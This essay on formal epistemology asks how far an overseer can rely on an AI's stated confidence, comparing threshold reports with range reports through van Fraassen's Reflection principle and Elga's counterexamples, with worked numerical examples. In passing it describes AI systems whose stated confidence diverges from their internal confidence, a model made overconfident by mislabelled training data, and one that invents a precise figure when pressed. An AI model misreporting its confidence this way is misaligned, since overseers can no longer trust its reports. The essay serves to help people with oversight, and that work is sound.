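# Relying on an AI's Stated Confidence: "At Least 90% Sure" versus "Between 60% and 70%"

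## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that answers a question or checks a piece of work can also state how confident it is in the result. Whoever oversees the system must then decide how much that statement should change their own opinion. This is a special case of an old problem in epistemology called deference to an expert, which asks how confident you should be in a claim once you learn how confident a better-informed party is. The obvious advice is to adopt the expert's confidence, but whether that advice is right depends on whether the expert states a minimum ("at least 90% sure") or a range ("between 60% and 70% sure").

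Suppose an AI is reviewing a patch, a proposed change to an existing program, for an overseer who respects its judgement about code. The AI may reply that it is at least 90% sure the patch is safe, or that it is between 60% and 70% sure. After "at least 90%", it seems natural for the overseer to be at least 90% sure too, and after "between 60% and 70%", to end up somewhere in that band. The question is whether the overseer may make a policy of going along with "at least" replies but not "between" replies.

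Software teams already get confidence reports in roughly both forms. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* has a model end its review with a verdict, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The plugin on Anthropic's *Code Review* page scores each suspected problem from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that clear a threshold of 80, so a programmer who sees only the comment learns just the minimum score. Ranges also appear in research. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has a model sort its own answer into one of ten confidence bands, including "Likely" (0.6–0.7).

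### Credence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 90% sure that the patch is safe has a credence of 0.9 in that claim. Let p be the claim that the patch is safe, π(p) the overseer's credence in p before the AI reports, and A(p) the AI's credence in p. π names one known set of credences, while A means "the AI's credences, whatever they turn out to be", so the overseer can be unsure what A(p) is and have credences about it. For example, π(A(p) ≥ 0.9) = 0.5 means that the overseer is 50% sure that the AI is at least 90% sure of p. Credences obey the rules of probability, so your credence in a claim and your credence in its negation add up to 1.

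The conditional probability of p given q is the probability of p on the supposition that q is true: π(p | q) = π(p and q) / π(q), provided π(q) is above 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the standard rule for learning, strict conditionalization: when you become certain of q and of nothing logically stronger, your new credence in p should equal your old credence in p conditional on q. So the overseer's present credences already determine the right response to each possible report.

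Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the overseer expects the AI to arrive at one of three credences.

| AI's credence that the patch is safe | Overseer's credence that the AI is in this state | Overseer's credence that the AI is in this state and the patch is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.130 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |

The last column sums to π(p) = 0.665. If the overseer learns that A(p) is at least 0.9, only the top row remains, and the new credence is 0.475 / 0.50 = 0.95. If the overseer learns that A(p) is between 0.6 and 0.7, only the middle row remains, and the new credence is 0.130 / 0.20 = 0.65. If the overseer learns only that A(p) is at least 0.6, the top two rows remain, and the new credence is 0.605 / 0.70, or about 0.86. This is well above 0.6 because "at least 0.6" includes cases where the AI is nearly certain. An AI with a credence of 0.65 could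 truthfully make either of the last two reports, but "between 0.6 and 0.7" would lower the overseer's credence from 0.665 to 0.65, while "at least 0.6" would raise it to about 0.86.

All of this assumes that the overseer becomes certain of something about A. Often a report won't make the overseer certain, because the AI may misstate its own confidence. Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule, handles this by averaging the overseer's credences under each possibility, weighted by how likely the overseer now thinks each one is. For example, "at least 90%" might leave the overseer only 0.8 confident that A(p) is at least 0.9. If the overseer's credence that the patch is safe is 0.95 given that A(p) is at least 0.9, and 0.38 given that it is below 0.9, the new credence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.836.

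### The claim, the credence and the words

The truth of a claim, the AI's credence in it, and the words the AI outputs are three different things. The patch is either safe or not, regardless of what anyone thinks. The AI's credence is a state of the AI, and the overseer sees only the words. Nearly all philosophical principles about deference concern credence. They specify what the overseer should do on learning A(p), the AI's credence in p, and assume that the words reveal it.

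It is a lot to assume that a language model has coherent credences and reports them honestly. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, treat a model's credence as hidden, since nobody can read it off the model's weights. They use a coherent credence function as a standard and do not assume that a model's actual state fits one. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an argument by Herrmann and Levinstein that attributing a belief to a model should rest on its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, not on a single verbal report. But the puzzle about "at least" and "between" arises even for an AI with perfectly coherent credences and honest reports, so we can grant both for now.

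An AI is calibrated if, for every number c, a fraction c of the claims it states with confidence c are true. The overseer in the table above assumes the AI is calibrated, since in each row the chance that the patch is safe equals the AI's credence.

Matta and colleagues point out that a system that always reports its own overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help you judge any particular answer. If 80% of a team's patches are safe, an AI that reports 0.8 for every patch is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone pick out the unsafe ones. Calibration also depends on the questions an AI is given. If the same AI reviews changes to login code, where perhaps half the patches are safe, and still reports 0.8, its confidence is too high by 0.3.

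An AI's stated confidence can be calibrated without being faithful to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures faithfulness separately from calibration, by comparing the number a model states with the probability it assigns internally to its chosen answer. The paper uses that probability as a stand-in for the model's credence and notes that it can itself be miscalibrated. An AI could assign 0.99 to each of its answers internally, say "80%" each time, and be right 80% of the time. Its statements would be calibrated but would misreport its credence. Another AI could report its credence exactly and still be badly overconfident. Zhang and colleagues found only weak item-by-item agreement between models' stated and internal confidence.

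### A range is two minimums

A threshold report gives a lower bound on the AI's credence, A(p) ≥ t. "At least 90% sure that the patch is safe" is a threshold report with t = 0.9. A range report gives a lower and an upper bound, l ≤ A(p) ≤ h. "Between 60% and 70%" is a range report with l = 0.6 and h = 0.7.

The two are close relatives. Dorst, in *Evidence*, a paper about the credences a person's own evidence supports, with no AI in it, notes the relation in a footnote, and it takes one line to derive. Because A(p) and A(not-p) add up to 1, the AI is at most 70% sure that the patch is safe exactly when it is at least 30% sure that the patch is unsafe. A ceiling on one claim is a floor under its negation. In general:

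A(p) is in [l, h] exactly when A(p) ≥ l and A(not-p) ≥ 1 − h.

"Between 60% and 70% sure that it is safe" means the same as "at least 60% sure that it is safe, and at least 30% sure that it is not". Likewise, a threshold report is a range report whose upper bound is 100%, so "at least 90% sure" means "between 90% and 100% sure".

Suppose the overseer accepts every threshold report, whatever the claim. Philosophers call this rule Simple Trust. An overseer who follows it and learns that the AI is at least t confident of something becomes at least t confident of it too. If the overseer learns only that A(p) ≥ 0.6, they will have a credence of at least 0.6 that the patch is safe. If they learn only that A(not-p) ≥ 0.3, they will have a credence of at least 0.3 that it is unsafe, and so at most 0.7 that it is safe. Now suppose the AI reports both facts together by saying "between 60% and 70%",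 and the overseer declines to adopt a credence in that range.

This policy looks inconsistent, because the overseer trusts the AI on each half of the sentence but not on the whole. The overseer could resolve this by also accepting range reports, as van Fraassen's Reflection principle requires, or by no longer accepting threshold reports. Dorst instead argues that a reasonable person should accept threshold reports but may still refuse range reports. If Dorst is right, the reasoning in the last paragraph that made the policy look inconsistent contains a mistake, though one that is hard to spot.

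### What confidence words report

People mostly express confidence without numbers, and Dorst observes that the ordinary vocabulary mostly sets lower bounds. Someone who is fairly confident that the patch is safe, and then becomes more confident, is still fairly confident, even if they are now very confident too. The same goes for thinking, suspecting or leaving open that it is safe. Because these words still apply however much confidence rises, they set no upper bound and work as threshold reports. A speaker can therefore say "It is likely safe, in fact almost certainly safe" without correcting themselves, whereas "I am between 60% and 70% sure, in fact 95% sure" is a correction.

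An obvious objection is that "rather likely" does seem to mean "and not very likely". Dorst replies that the speaker only suggests this, just as "Jane is rather tall" suggests, but does not entail, that Jane isn't very tall.

Institutions can set their own definitions of probability words, and these definitions differ. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define "likely" for climate scientists as a probability of 66–100%, which is a minimum. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for intelligence analysts, puts "likely" at 55–80% and "very likely" at 80–95%. An event with a probability of 90% is therefore "likely" in a climate assessment but "very likely", and not "likely", in an intelligence assessment. The climate scale does have one term in the middle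 with both a lower and an upper bound, "about as likely as not", at 33–66%. An overseer who treats minimums and ranges differently has to know which definitions the AI is using.

Both bodies also have a separate scale for "confidence", meaning the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. The climate guidance forbids reading that scale as a probability. An AI trained on such documents could well use the word in that sense, and its "high confidence" would then describe the evidence rather than state a credence.

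According to the Lockean thesis, which Foley named after some remarks of John Locke's, to believe a claim is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold between ½ and 1. If so, "I believe the patch is safe" is a threshold report with the number left out. The strong version of the thesis sets one threshold for every rational believer in every situation, while the weak version lets the threshold vary with the believer or the context.

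The strong version leads to Kyburg's lottery paradox. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 100 tickets. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so you believe it will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, yet you also believe that one will win. Kyburg concluded that you can rationally believe each of these claims without believing all of them together. Many others blame the strong version instead. On either view, an overseer cannot infer that an AI is confident in a whole piece of work from its belief about each part. Suppose a patch touches 100 files and the AI truthfully reports of each one that it believes the file is free of bugs. If its credence is 0.99 for each file and the files are independent, its credence that the whole patch is free of bugs is about 0.37.

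Nobody has settled where the threshold for belief sits, either. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that the everyday notion of belief is compatible with having relatively little confidence. *Strong belief is ordinary* replies that their result is important but does not show that the stronger notion found in epistemology is foreign to common sense. In an old CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but reached no satisfactory agreement on "we believe". An overseer who accepts every threshold report can therefore accept "I believe it is safe" without knowing how much confidence it expresses.

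### Three things a range can mean

So far, "between 60% and 70%" has meant bounds on one exact credence. If the AI's credence is 0.64, for example, it reports the band that contains 0.64. The bands in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* work this way, and the formal literature also generally assumes exact credences. Dorst explicitly treats this assumption as an idealization, like point particles on frictionless planes.

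A range can also describe an opinion that is itself inexact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a coin that experiments have shown to be fair with an ancient, misshapen one. A credence of exactly ½ in heads seems right for the fair coin but falsely precise for the ancient one. Some philosophers therefore represent an opinion by a set of probability functions, a "credal committee" whose members each update by conditioning. The committee might agree on ½ for the fair coin and spread over the entire interval from 0 to 1 for the ancient one. An AI with a similarly inexact opinion about an unfamiliar codebase could say "between 60% and 70%" without having an exact figure in mind. It would have no more precise figure to give an overseer who asked, whereas an AI with a credence of 0.64 would.

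A range can also describe a quantity rather than a credence. "The update will take 10 to 20 minutes, with 90% confidence" gives a range of minutes. The AI's credence that the time falls in that range is at least 0.9, so this is a threshold report. Climate assessments routinely make such reports. Under the rules of Mastrandrea and colleagues, calling an interval for some future change "likely" means that the change has at least a 66% probability of falling inside it. If the speaker means exactly 90%, however, the statement is a range report with both bounds at 0.9.

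## Van Fraassen's Reflection principle

Reflection began as a rule about one person at two times. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed it in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Let π be your credences now, and let F be your credences at some later time, whatever they turn out to be. For any claim p and any number x, the rule is:

π(p | F(p) = x) = x, whenever the left side is defined.

Suppose you are about to spend the afternoon reading a patch. Under the Reflection principle, on the supposition that you will end the afternoon 0.8 sure that the patch is safe, you should be 0.8 sure that it is. This doesn't mean you should be 0.8 sure now, since you don't know how sure you will end up. If you think you are equally likely to end up at 0.8 or at 0.3, you should now be at 0.55. In general, your present credence should be the average of the credences you might come to have, weighted by how likely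 you think each one is.

### Why defer to your later self

One of van Fraassen's arguments used a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to you but that together lose you money whatever happens. Suppose you break the rule by being 0.6 sure that the patch is safe on the supposition that you will be 0.4 sure of it tomorrow. You also think there is a 0.2 chance that you will be 0.4 sure tomorrow. A bookie sells you a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the patch is safe, with your money back if tomorrow's credence is anything but 0.4. For another $2, the bookie sells you a ticket that pays $10 if tomorrow's credence is 0.4. Both prices are fair by your own credences. If you wake up with a credence of 0.4, you will think $40 a fair price for the first ticket, and the bookie buys it back for that. With the $10 from the second ticket, you have received $50 and paid $62. If you wake up with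 any other credence, you get your $60 back and have lost $2.

It is not obvious what the Dutch book argument for Reflection shows. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, stopped relying on it because the theory of decision behind it may be too simple. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) makes the more damaging objection that the argument needs dubious assumptions of infallibility, and that without them a person who violates Reflection but always updates by conditioning faces no sure loss. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, keeps the Dutch book but draws a weaker conclusion from it. He treats the loss as a symptom of putting two prices on what is, by your own standards, the same bet, which leaves open what you should do about that.

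Huttegger's main argument is based on the accuracy of credences instead of bets. A credence's score is its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. On the supposition that tomorrow's credence is 0.4, the same rule-breaker now expects that credence to score 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28, and expects a credence of 0.6 to score 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. So the rule-breaker expects to adopt a credence that is worse, as they see it now, than another they could have adopted on the same information. Someone who satisfies Reflection never expects this.

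Van Fraassen's other reason is that saying "it will probably rain" expresses a commitment, much as a promise does, and does not just report the speaker's psychology. His 1995 paper gives the example of someone who answers a marriage proposal with "I fully intend to marry you", then adds that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage when nothing beyond the person's control gets in the way. The whole answer may be true, but the speaker is now forecasting their own behaviour. Someone who expects to form opinions badly, when forming them well is in their power, has likewise stopped standing behind their own judgement.

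The 1995 paper also restates the rule, using the example of a weather forecaster. At 6 p.m. the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. But under the forecaster's own manual for handling overnight data, the 8 a.m. update will put the chance below 20% whatever the data show. People use the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, and under the manual the evening forecast is certain to be too high. Van Fraassen concludes that your opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions you think you may later have about it, a rule he calls General Reflection. Anyone who is certain to change their credences only by conditioning satisfies it automatically, because their present credence is always a weighted average of their credences conditional on each thing they might learn.

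Van Fraassen applies General Reflection to estimates of quantities as well as to credences in single events. In that form, although it looks weaker than the 1984 formula, it implies the formula for anyone who has exact credences and always knows what they are. Always knowing one's own credences is a stronger assumption than it may seem, and Elga's cases against Reflection depend on a closely related one.

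### From later selves to AIs

Nothing in the formula requires the later credences to be yours. Replace F with A, the AI's credences, and it becomes a rule for an overseer:

π(p | A(p) = x) = x.

Philosophers had long made such substitutions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) lists a family of principles with this structure. In some, the expert is a smarter and better-informed person. In others, it is the objective chance of an event, so if you learn that a coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, you should be 0.3 sure of heads. In others, it is the credence your evidence supports, which may differ from the credence you actually have.

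Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the version about experts is the fundamental one. If a teletransporter makes two copies of a traveller, philosophers may dispute whether either copy is the same person as the original, but what a copy should believe depends only on its evidence, however that dispute is settled. So your later self has no special authority just for being you, and Hedden would replace van Fraassen's rule with a rule of deferring to whomever you take to be an expert. On this view, an overseer who defers to an AI and a person who defers to the opinion they will hold after an afternoon's reading do so for the same reason.

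The range form of the rule follows from the exact form. Suppose the overseer learns only that A(p) lies between l and h. The AI's credence then has some exact value x in that band, and for each such value the exact form sets the overseer's credence at x. By the rules of probability, the overseer's credence given the whole band is the average of these values, weighted by how likely each one is:

π(p | A(p) is in [l, h]) = Σ x · π(A(p) = x | A(p) is in [l, h]), summing over the values x in [l, h].

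An average of numbers between l and h is itself between l and h. So:

π(p | A(p) is in [l, h]) is in [l, h].

For example, suppose the overseer learns that the AI's credence is between 0.6 and 0.7, and thinks it is exactly 0.62 with probability 0.5, 0.65 with probability 0.3 and 0.70 with probability 0.2. The overseer's new credence is then 0.31 + 0.195 + 0.14 = 0.645. Dorst's official statement of Reflection is the range form, which includes the exact form as the case l = h. Setting h = 1 gives the rule for threshold reports, so an overseer who reflects the AI accepts both "at least 90%" and "between 60% and 70%".

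An overseer who reflects an AI defers to it very heavily. The overseer's own credence, π(p), does not appear on the right-hand side, so it makes no further difference once the overseer knows the AI's credence. Suppose one overseer starts out 0.3 sure that the patch is safe and another 0.9 sure, and both reflect the AI. If they learn that A(p) = 0.65, both end up at exactly 0.65. Their earlier disagreement amounted to a disagreement about the AI's credence, which the first expected to average 0.3 and the second 0.9.

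Adopting the AI's credence makes sense only if the AI has taken into account everything relevant that the overseer knows. If the overseer also knows that the patch's author broke the login page last week, and the AI never saw that, the overseer has a reason to hold a credence other than 0.65. It then makes sense to ask what the AI's credence would be if it had that fact too.

The conditional form of the rule also requires more than correct averages, as Dorst and colleagues point out. For example, an AI that is always 0.8 confident of the wrong verdict might review a patch that the overseer thinks is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The overseer expects A(p) to be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, which averages to the overseer's own 0.5. But on learning that the AI is 0.8 sure the patch is safe, the overseer should be certain that it is unsafe.

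An overseer who reflects an AI should also be willing to base decisions on its credences, a result that Dorst and colleagues credit to Brian Skyrms and Huttegger. Suppose the overseer can ship the patch or hold it. Shipping is worth 1 if the patch is safe and −4 if it isn't, and holding is worth 0, so shipping is better only at a credence above 0.8. As in the earlier table, the overseer thinks the AI's credence will be 0.95 with probability 0.5, 0.65 with probability 0.2 and 0.20 with probability 0.3. The overseer's own credence is 0.665, at which shipping has an expected value of −0.675, so an overseer acting alone holds the patch and gets 0. An overseer who relies on the AI's credence ships only when it is 0.95. Shipping is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, and the overseer gives this case a probability of 0.5, so the policy has an expected value of 0.375.

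The general proof begins with an overseer who reflects the AI. On learning the AI's credences, this overseer would use them to calculate each option's expected payoff, with the payoffs still set by the overseer's own values. The option that is best by the AI's credences is therefore also best by the overseer's updated credences. This is true whatever the AI's credences turn out to be, so on average the policy of choosing that option does at least as well as any option the overseer could choose beforehand.

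The converse holds for an immodest expert, one that is certain that its credences are the ones deserving deference. If you would rather use such an expert's credences than your own for any decision, you must reflect it. Huttegger's *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) similarly concludes that a Reflection-type rule follows if learning never foreseeably leads to harmful decisions, even when nobody can describe how the learning works.

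### Forgetting and drugs

Critics quickly found cases in which deferring to your later self looks foolish. In William Talbott's example, you are sure that you had a croissant for breakfast this morning. In a year you will have forgotten, and since you rarely eat croissants, you will think it unlikely that you had one on this day. Reflection requires you to be 0.1 sure of the croissant now, supposing you will be 0.1 sure of it next year, even though you have just eaten it.

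Van Fraassen answers that next year you should have an opinion about how many croissants a week you used to eat, but none about whether you ate one on this particular day. Having no opinion means having a range from 0 to 1, and any present credence falls inside that range. This reply is strained, because someone who used to eat a croissant one morning in ten has good reason to be about 0.1 sure of having eaten one on an arbitrary morning. Van Fraassen also concedes in a note that appealing to inexact future opinions fails if you are completely certain now and there is some chance that your later opinion will be definitely lower. Huttegger has a better answer, which is to accept that the case violates Reflection and treat the violation as a sign of a defect in how you handle evidence. The defect is forgetting, even though remembering everything wouldn't be worth the effort. You don't have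 to be any less sure now of what you ate.

David Christensen's objection involves a drug that will make you confident you can fly. Reflection requires you to be 0.99 sure now that you can fly, supposing that you will be 0.99 sure tomorrow. Christensen thought that obeying Reflection in such cases "would be downright stupid". In a more ordinary example from Maher (1992), you should now discount whatever you will think of your driving once you are drunk.

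Van Fraassen's defence poses a dilemma. If the drug leaves you in control of how you form opinions, you can commit yourself to discounting the feeling of certainty, because you were forewarned. Van Fraassen compares this to people who predict rain when their chilblains ache and who, when the condition worsens, start to require a stronger ache before they predict rain. If the drug takes that control away, what you say tomorrow is no more your opinion than what you mutter in your sleep, and the rule doesn't apply. Maher insists that the drunk driver's overconfidence is a genuine opinion, and it is hard to disagree. Richard Jeffrey proposed restricting the rule to changes of mind that you regard as reasonable. Van Fraassen resisted this because it revises the principle, which he thought could be defended as it stands.

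Of these options, only Jeffrey's restriction helps an overseer. Under it, the overseer defers to the AI as long as they think it has their relevant evidence and responds to it well. Half of van Fraassen's defence depends on a promise to manage your own opinions well, which nobody can make on an AI's behalf. The other half would let the overseer deny that a corrupted model has opinions at all, but the overseer would still have to decide what to do with the number it gave.

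The two objections correspond to two ways an AI can fail to qualify. Suppose an AI reads a project's security requirements, works for hours, and loses them when the software around it shortens the conversation to save space. It may reason flawlessly from what is left, but like the person who has forgotten breakfast, it lacks evidence it once had, and an overseer who still has the requirements shouldn't defer to it on anything that depends on them. Another AI might have all the evidence but mishandle it because its developers trained it on examples in which somebody had labelled a type of insecure code as safe. If the overseer knows about the labels and learns that this AI is 0.95 sure a patch is safe, the overseer might reasonably be only 0.5 sure. The overseer can still learn from such an AI, as the chilblain sufferers learn from their aches, by working out how often it has been right in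 the past when it was 0.95 sure, but this uses the AI as an instrument instead of adopting its confidence as Reflection requires.

An overseer can suspect the AI of error and still satisfy Reflection. Van Fraassen shows this with a factor s, which is above 1 if the expert is underconfident and below 1 if it is overconfident. If the AI's credence is 0.6 and the overseer thinks s is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, the patch's chance of being safe is either 0.72 or 0.48, which average to 0.6. The overseer has to depart from the AI's credence only if they expect it to be overconfident or underconfident on average.

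None of this gives an overseer a reason to treat minimums and ranges differently. If bad training makes an AI 0.95 sure of nearly everything, "at least 90%" is as useless as "between 90% and 97%". The same is true of the AI that lost the security requirements. An argument for accepting minimums but refusing ranges has to start with a sane, well-informed agent, as Elga's unmarked clock example does.

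### When the range is the whole opinion

The derivation of the range form assumed that the AI has one exact credence within the band. If its opinion is inexact, and a set of probability functions represents it better than any single one, there is no exact value to average over. Van Fraassen worded General Reflection to cover inexact opinions as well. For example, a person who thinks rain is at least twice but at most three times as likely as not has a range from 2/3 to 3/4, and General Reflection requires that range to fit with the opinions they expect to have later.

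Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) presents a coin case that seems to show that a range of credences can't always satisfy Reflection. Suppose you have no evidence at all about a claim p, so your committee's credences in p cover everything from 0 to 1. White knows whether p is true. He paints over both faces of a fair coin and writes "p" on one and "not-p" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin in front of you and it lands with "p" showing. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

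Before the toss, your credence in heads was ½. Now that "p" is showing, you know that the coin landed heads exactly if p is true, so your opinions about heads and p have to match. Suppose a committee member's credence in p is x. For that member, "p" would show if the coin landed heads and p is true (probability x/2) or if it landed tails and p is false (probability (1 − x)/2). These add up to ½, so the member's new credence in heads is (x/2) / ½ = x. Since x runs from 0 to 1 across the committee, your exact ½ has spread over the whole interval. If "not-p" had shown, the member would have moved to 1 − x, and the committee would have spread just as widely. Philosophers call this spreading dilation.

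So you know before the toss that your credence in heads will go from ½ to "anywhere between 0 and 1", whichever face comes up. If you should now adopt any opinion you are certain to have later, you should already have that credence in heads, even though you know the coin is fair. White finds this absurd and attributes it to the committee model. He thinks you should have had a credence of ½ in p from the start.

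James Joyce defends the committee in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). The two possible later opinions cover the same range but are different. A member who is 0.9 sure of p moves to 0.9 in heads if "p" shows and to 0.1 if "not-p" shows. Those outcomes are equally likely, so they average to ½, as do every other member's. Each member satisfies Reflection, and you do not know in advance which way any of them will move. Van Fraassen's notes suggest the same member-by-member reading, on which an inexact opinion satisfies Reflection if it is what a set of exact opinions that satisfy Reflection have in common. The coin case doesn't violate General Reflection either, since ½ lies between 0 and 1.

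Later authors have not all accepted this. Brett Topey's *Coin Flips, Credences and the Reflection Principle* (2012) argues that Joyce's account, combined with Reflection, still leads to inconsistency, so defenders of inexact credences must reject Reflection or accept an exact credence in White's case. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum's *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015) supports Joyce with a different argument. They argue that learning that two claims are either both true or both false has surprising effects even for exact credences, so the surprise is poor evidence against the committee. The arithmetic above supports them, since someone with an exact credence of 0.9 in p also jumps from ½ to 0.9 in heads on seeing a painted "p".

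Joyce's reply seems right about Reflection, but it leaves a problem for decisions. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $3 if the coin lands heads. At a credence of ½ the ticket is worth $1.50, so you should buy it. After the toss, some members of your committee value it at almost nothing, and if you act only when every member agrees, you turn it down. You can therefore foresee that looking at the coin will lead you to turn down a good bet. With exact credences, Reflection ruled out losses of this kind.

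The same thing can happen to an AI. Suppose half of a team's patches are safe, and a perfectly accurate test marks each one "1" or "0", but the AI has no evidence about which mark means "pass". Before it reads the mark, its credence that the patch is safe is ½. Afterwards, whichever mark it sees, its credence ranges from 0 to 1. It could truthfully have reported "at least 50%" before and can only report "at least 0%" now, though nothing it has learned counts against the patch. An overseer who hears only the minimum can't tell whether the AI has found a bug. Hearing the maximum as well would help, because a bug would lower that too.

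A high minimum is informative even when the opinion is inexact. "At least 0.6" then means that every member of the committee is at least 0.6 sure. The overseer can check such reports against the record by seeing whether at least 60% of the claims with a lower end of 0.6 or more turned out true. Sometimes the minimum is also all there is to report. Van Fraassen describes an opinion that amounts to no more than "at least one ninth as likely as not", which is a range from 0.1 to 1. If an AI with an opinion like that reports "at least 10%" and the overseer asks for a more exact figure, the AI will either give none or make one up.

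## Elga's cases against Reflection

The person who has forgotten breakfast has lost evidence, and the person who has taken the drug no longer reasons well, so a defender of Reflection can say that neither deserves deference. Adam Elga's cases are harder to dismiss because in them Reflection requires you to adopt the opinion of someone sane and well informed.

### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) describes an experiment on a volunteer, usually called Beauty. On Sunday, researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

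Elga argues that she should be 1/3 sure of heads when she wakes. It could be Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. The two tails wakings feel exactly alike, so she should think them equally likely. The researchers wake her on Monday either way, so they could just as well toss the coin afterwards. If she learned that it was Monday, she should therefore be 1/2 sure of heads, as with any fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. The two Monday wakings are then equally likely too, so each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. Those who answer 1/2 argue that she learns nothing on waking that she didn't already expect.

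If Elga is right, on Sunday Beauty is 1/2 sure of heads and certain that she will be 1/3 sure of it on Monday. She will not have forgotten anything by then, since the drug comes later. But Reflection requires her to be 1/3 sure on Sunday that a fair coin will land heads, and van Fraassen's weaker General Reflection requires the same.

Anna Mahtani replies that Reflection is incomplete until it specifies how you pick out the person and the time. Her example is a card game with three players. The dealer secretly makes one player the "mug", who gets a black card, and another the "lucky player", who gets a red one. The third player's card comes at random from a full pack. Before anyone looks, each player is 1/2 sure that two of the cards are red. After looking at their own cards, the mug will be 1/3 sure and the lucky player 2/3 sure. You know this in advance, and you know both will have all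 your evidence and more, but you can't adopt both credences.

You shouldn't defer to the mug as the mug, because the mug doesn't know that they are the mug. If they found out, they would go back to ½, since the mug was always going to get a black card. If the mug is Bob, you can still defer to him as Bob, because he knows that he is Bob and you don't know in advance what he will think. Beauty on Monday is in the mug's position, since she doesn't know that it is Monday.

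An overseer who runs three copies of an AI on one patch can make the same mistake. It may be reasonable to defer to copy 2, but not to "whichever copy turns out least confident", since that copy doesn't know it is the least confident. This mistake is easy to avoid, so Sleeping Beauty gives an overseer little reason to refuse range reports. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* reaches the compatible result that General Reflection holds for agents who forget nothing and always know what time it is. For agents who lose track of time, even stating the principle is not straightforward.

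### The unmarked clock

Specifying the person and the time does not help with Elga's other case. The case comes from Timothy Williamson, who used an unmarked dial to argue that you can know something even when your evidence makes it very improbable that you know it. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, turned the example into a puzzle about Reflection, and Elga then gave it the following form.

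You glance at a clock with no marks on its face, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. It reads 12:17, but your eyes aren't good enough to tell that from 12:16 or 12:18. So you are about 33% confident in each of those times, and 99% confident in the claim H that the time is within a minute of 12:17. If the hand had pointed to a different minute, you should have spread your confidence the same way around that minute.

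Whether 99% is the right confidence to have in H depends on what the clock reads. If it reads 12:17, 99% is right. If it reads 12:18, you should have divided your confidence between 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19, and since H excludes 12:19, you should have been only about 66% confident in H. You should also have been about 66% confident if it reads 12:16. You think it twice as likely that the clock reads 12:16 or 12:18 as that it reads 12:17. So, given your own beliefs, 99% is certainly not too low and is probably too high, yet you seem to have no reason to lower it.

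The expert here isn't a person. It is the set of credences that would be perfectly rational for you to have in your situation, and Reflection requires your own credence to be an average of the values that you think might be rational. Christensen's version shows how far off the average can be. Chloe is looking at a hand that points to 21 minutes. Her credence is 0.3 that it is at 21, 0.2 for each of 20 and 22, 0.1 for each of 19 and 23, and, to fill in the rest, 0.05 for each of 18 and 24. She also knows that this pattern is the rational one, centred wherever the hand happens to be. The average of the credences in "21" that might be rational for her is then:

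0.3 × 0.3 + 2 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 2 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 2 × (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.195.

Reflection requires 0.195, but the rational credence is 0.3.

Christensen considers letting Chloe ignore her beliefs about what is rational, but finds this hard to accept because such beliefs clearly matter in other cases. Suppose you have studied a lot of racing data and are 0.4 sure that a certain horse will finish in the money. A trustworthy oracle then tells you that your data support a credence between 0.6 and 0.8. This is a range report about an expert, and it would be silly not to move into that range.

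The important difference between the oracle's range and the clock's is that learning which credence your racing data support tells you nothing further about the horse, while learning which credence is rational for someone looking at the clock tells you something about where the hand is.

### An AI reading the dial

An example with made-up numbers shows how this affects a range report. An AI looks at an unmarked dial and always gives credence ½ to the minute the hand is at and ¼ to each minute next to it. The overseer can't see the dial, thinks all 60 minutes equally likely, and knows how the AI's credences depend on the hand's position. Let p be the claim that the hand is at 20.

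| Position of the hand | AI's credence in p | Overseer's credence that the hand is there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/60 |
| 19 or 21 | 1/4 | 2/60 |
| anywhere else | 0 | 57/60 |

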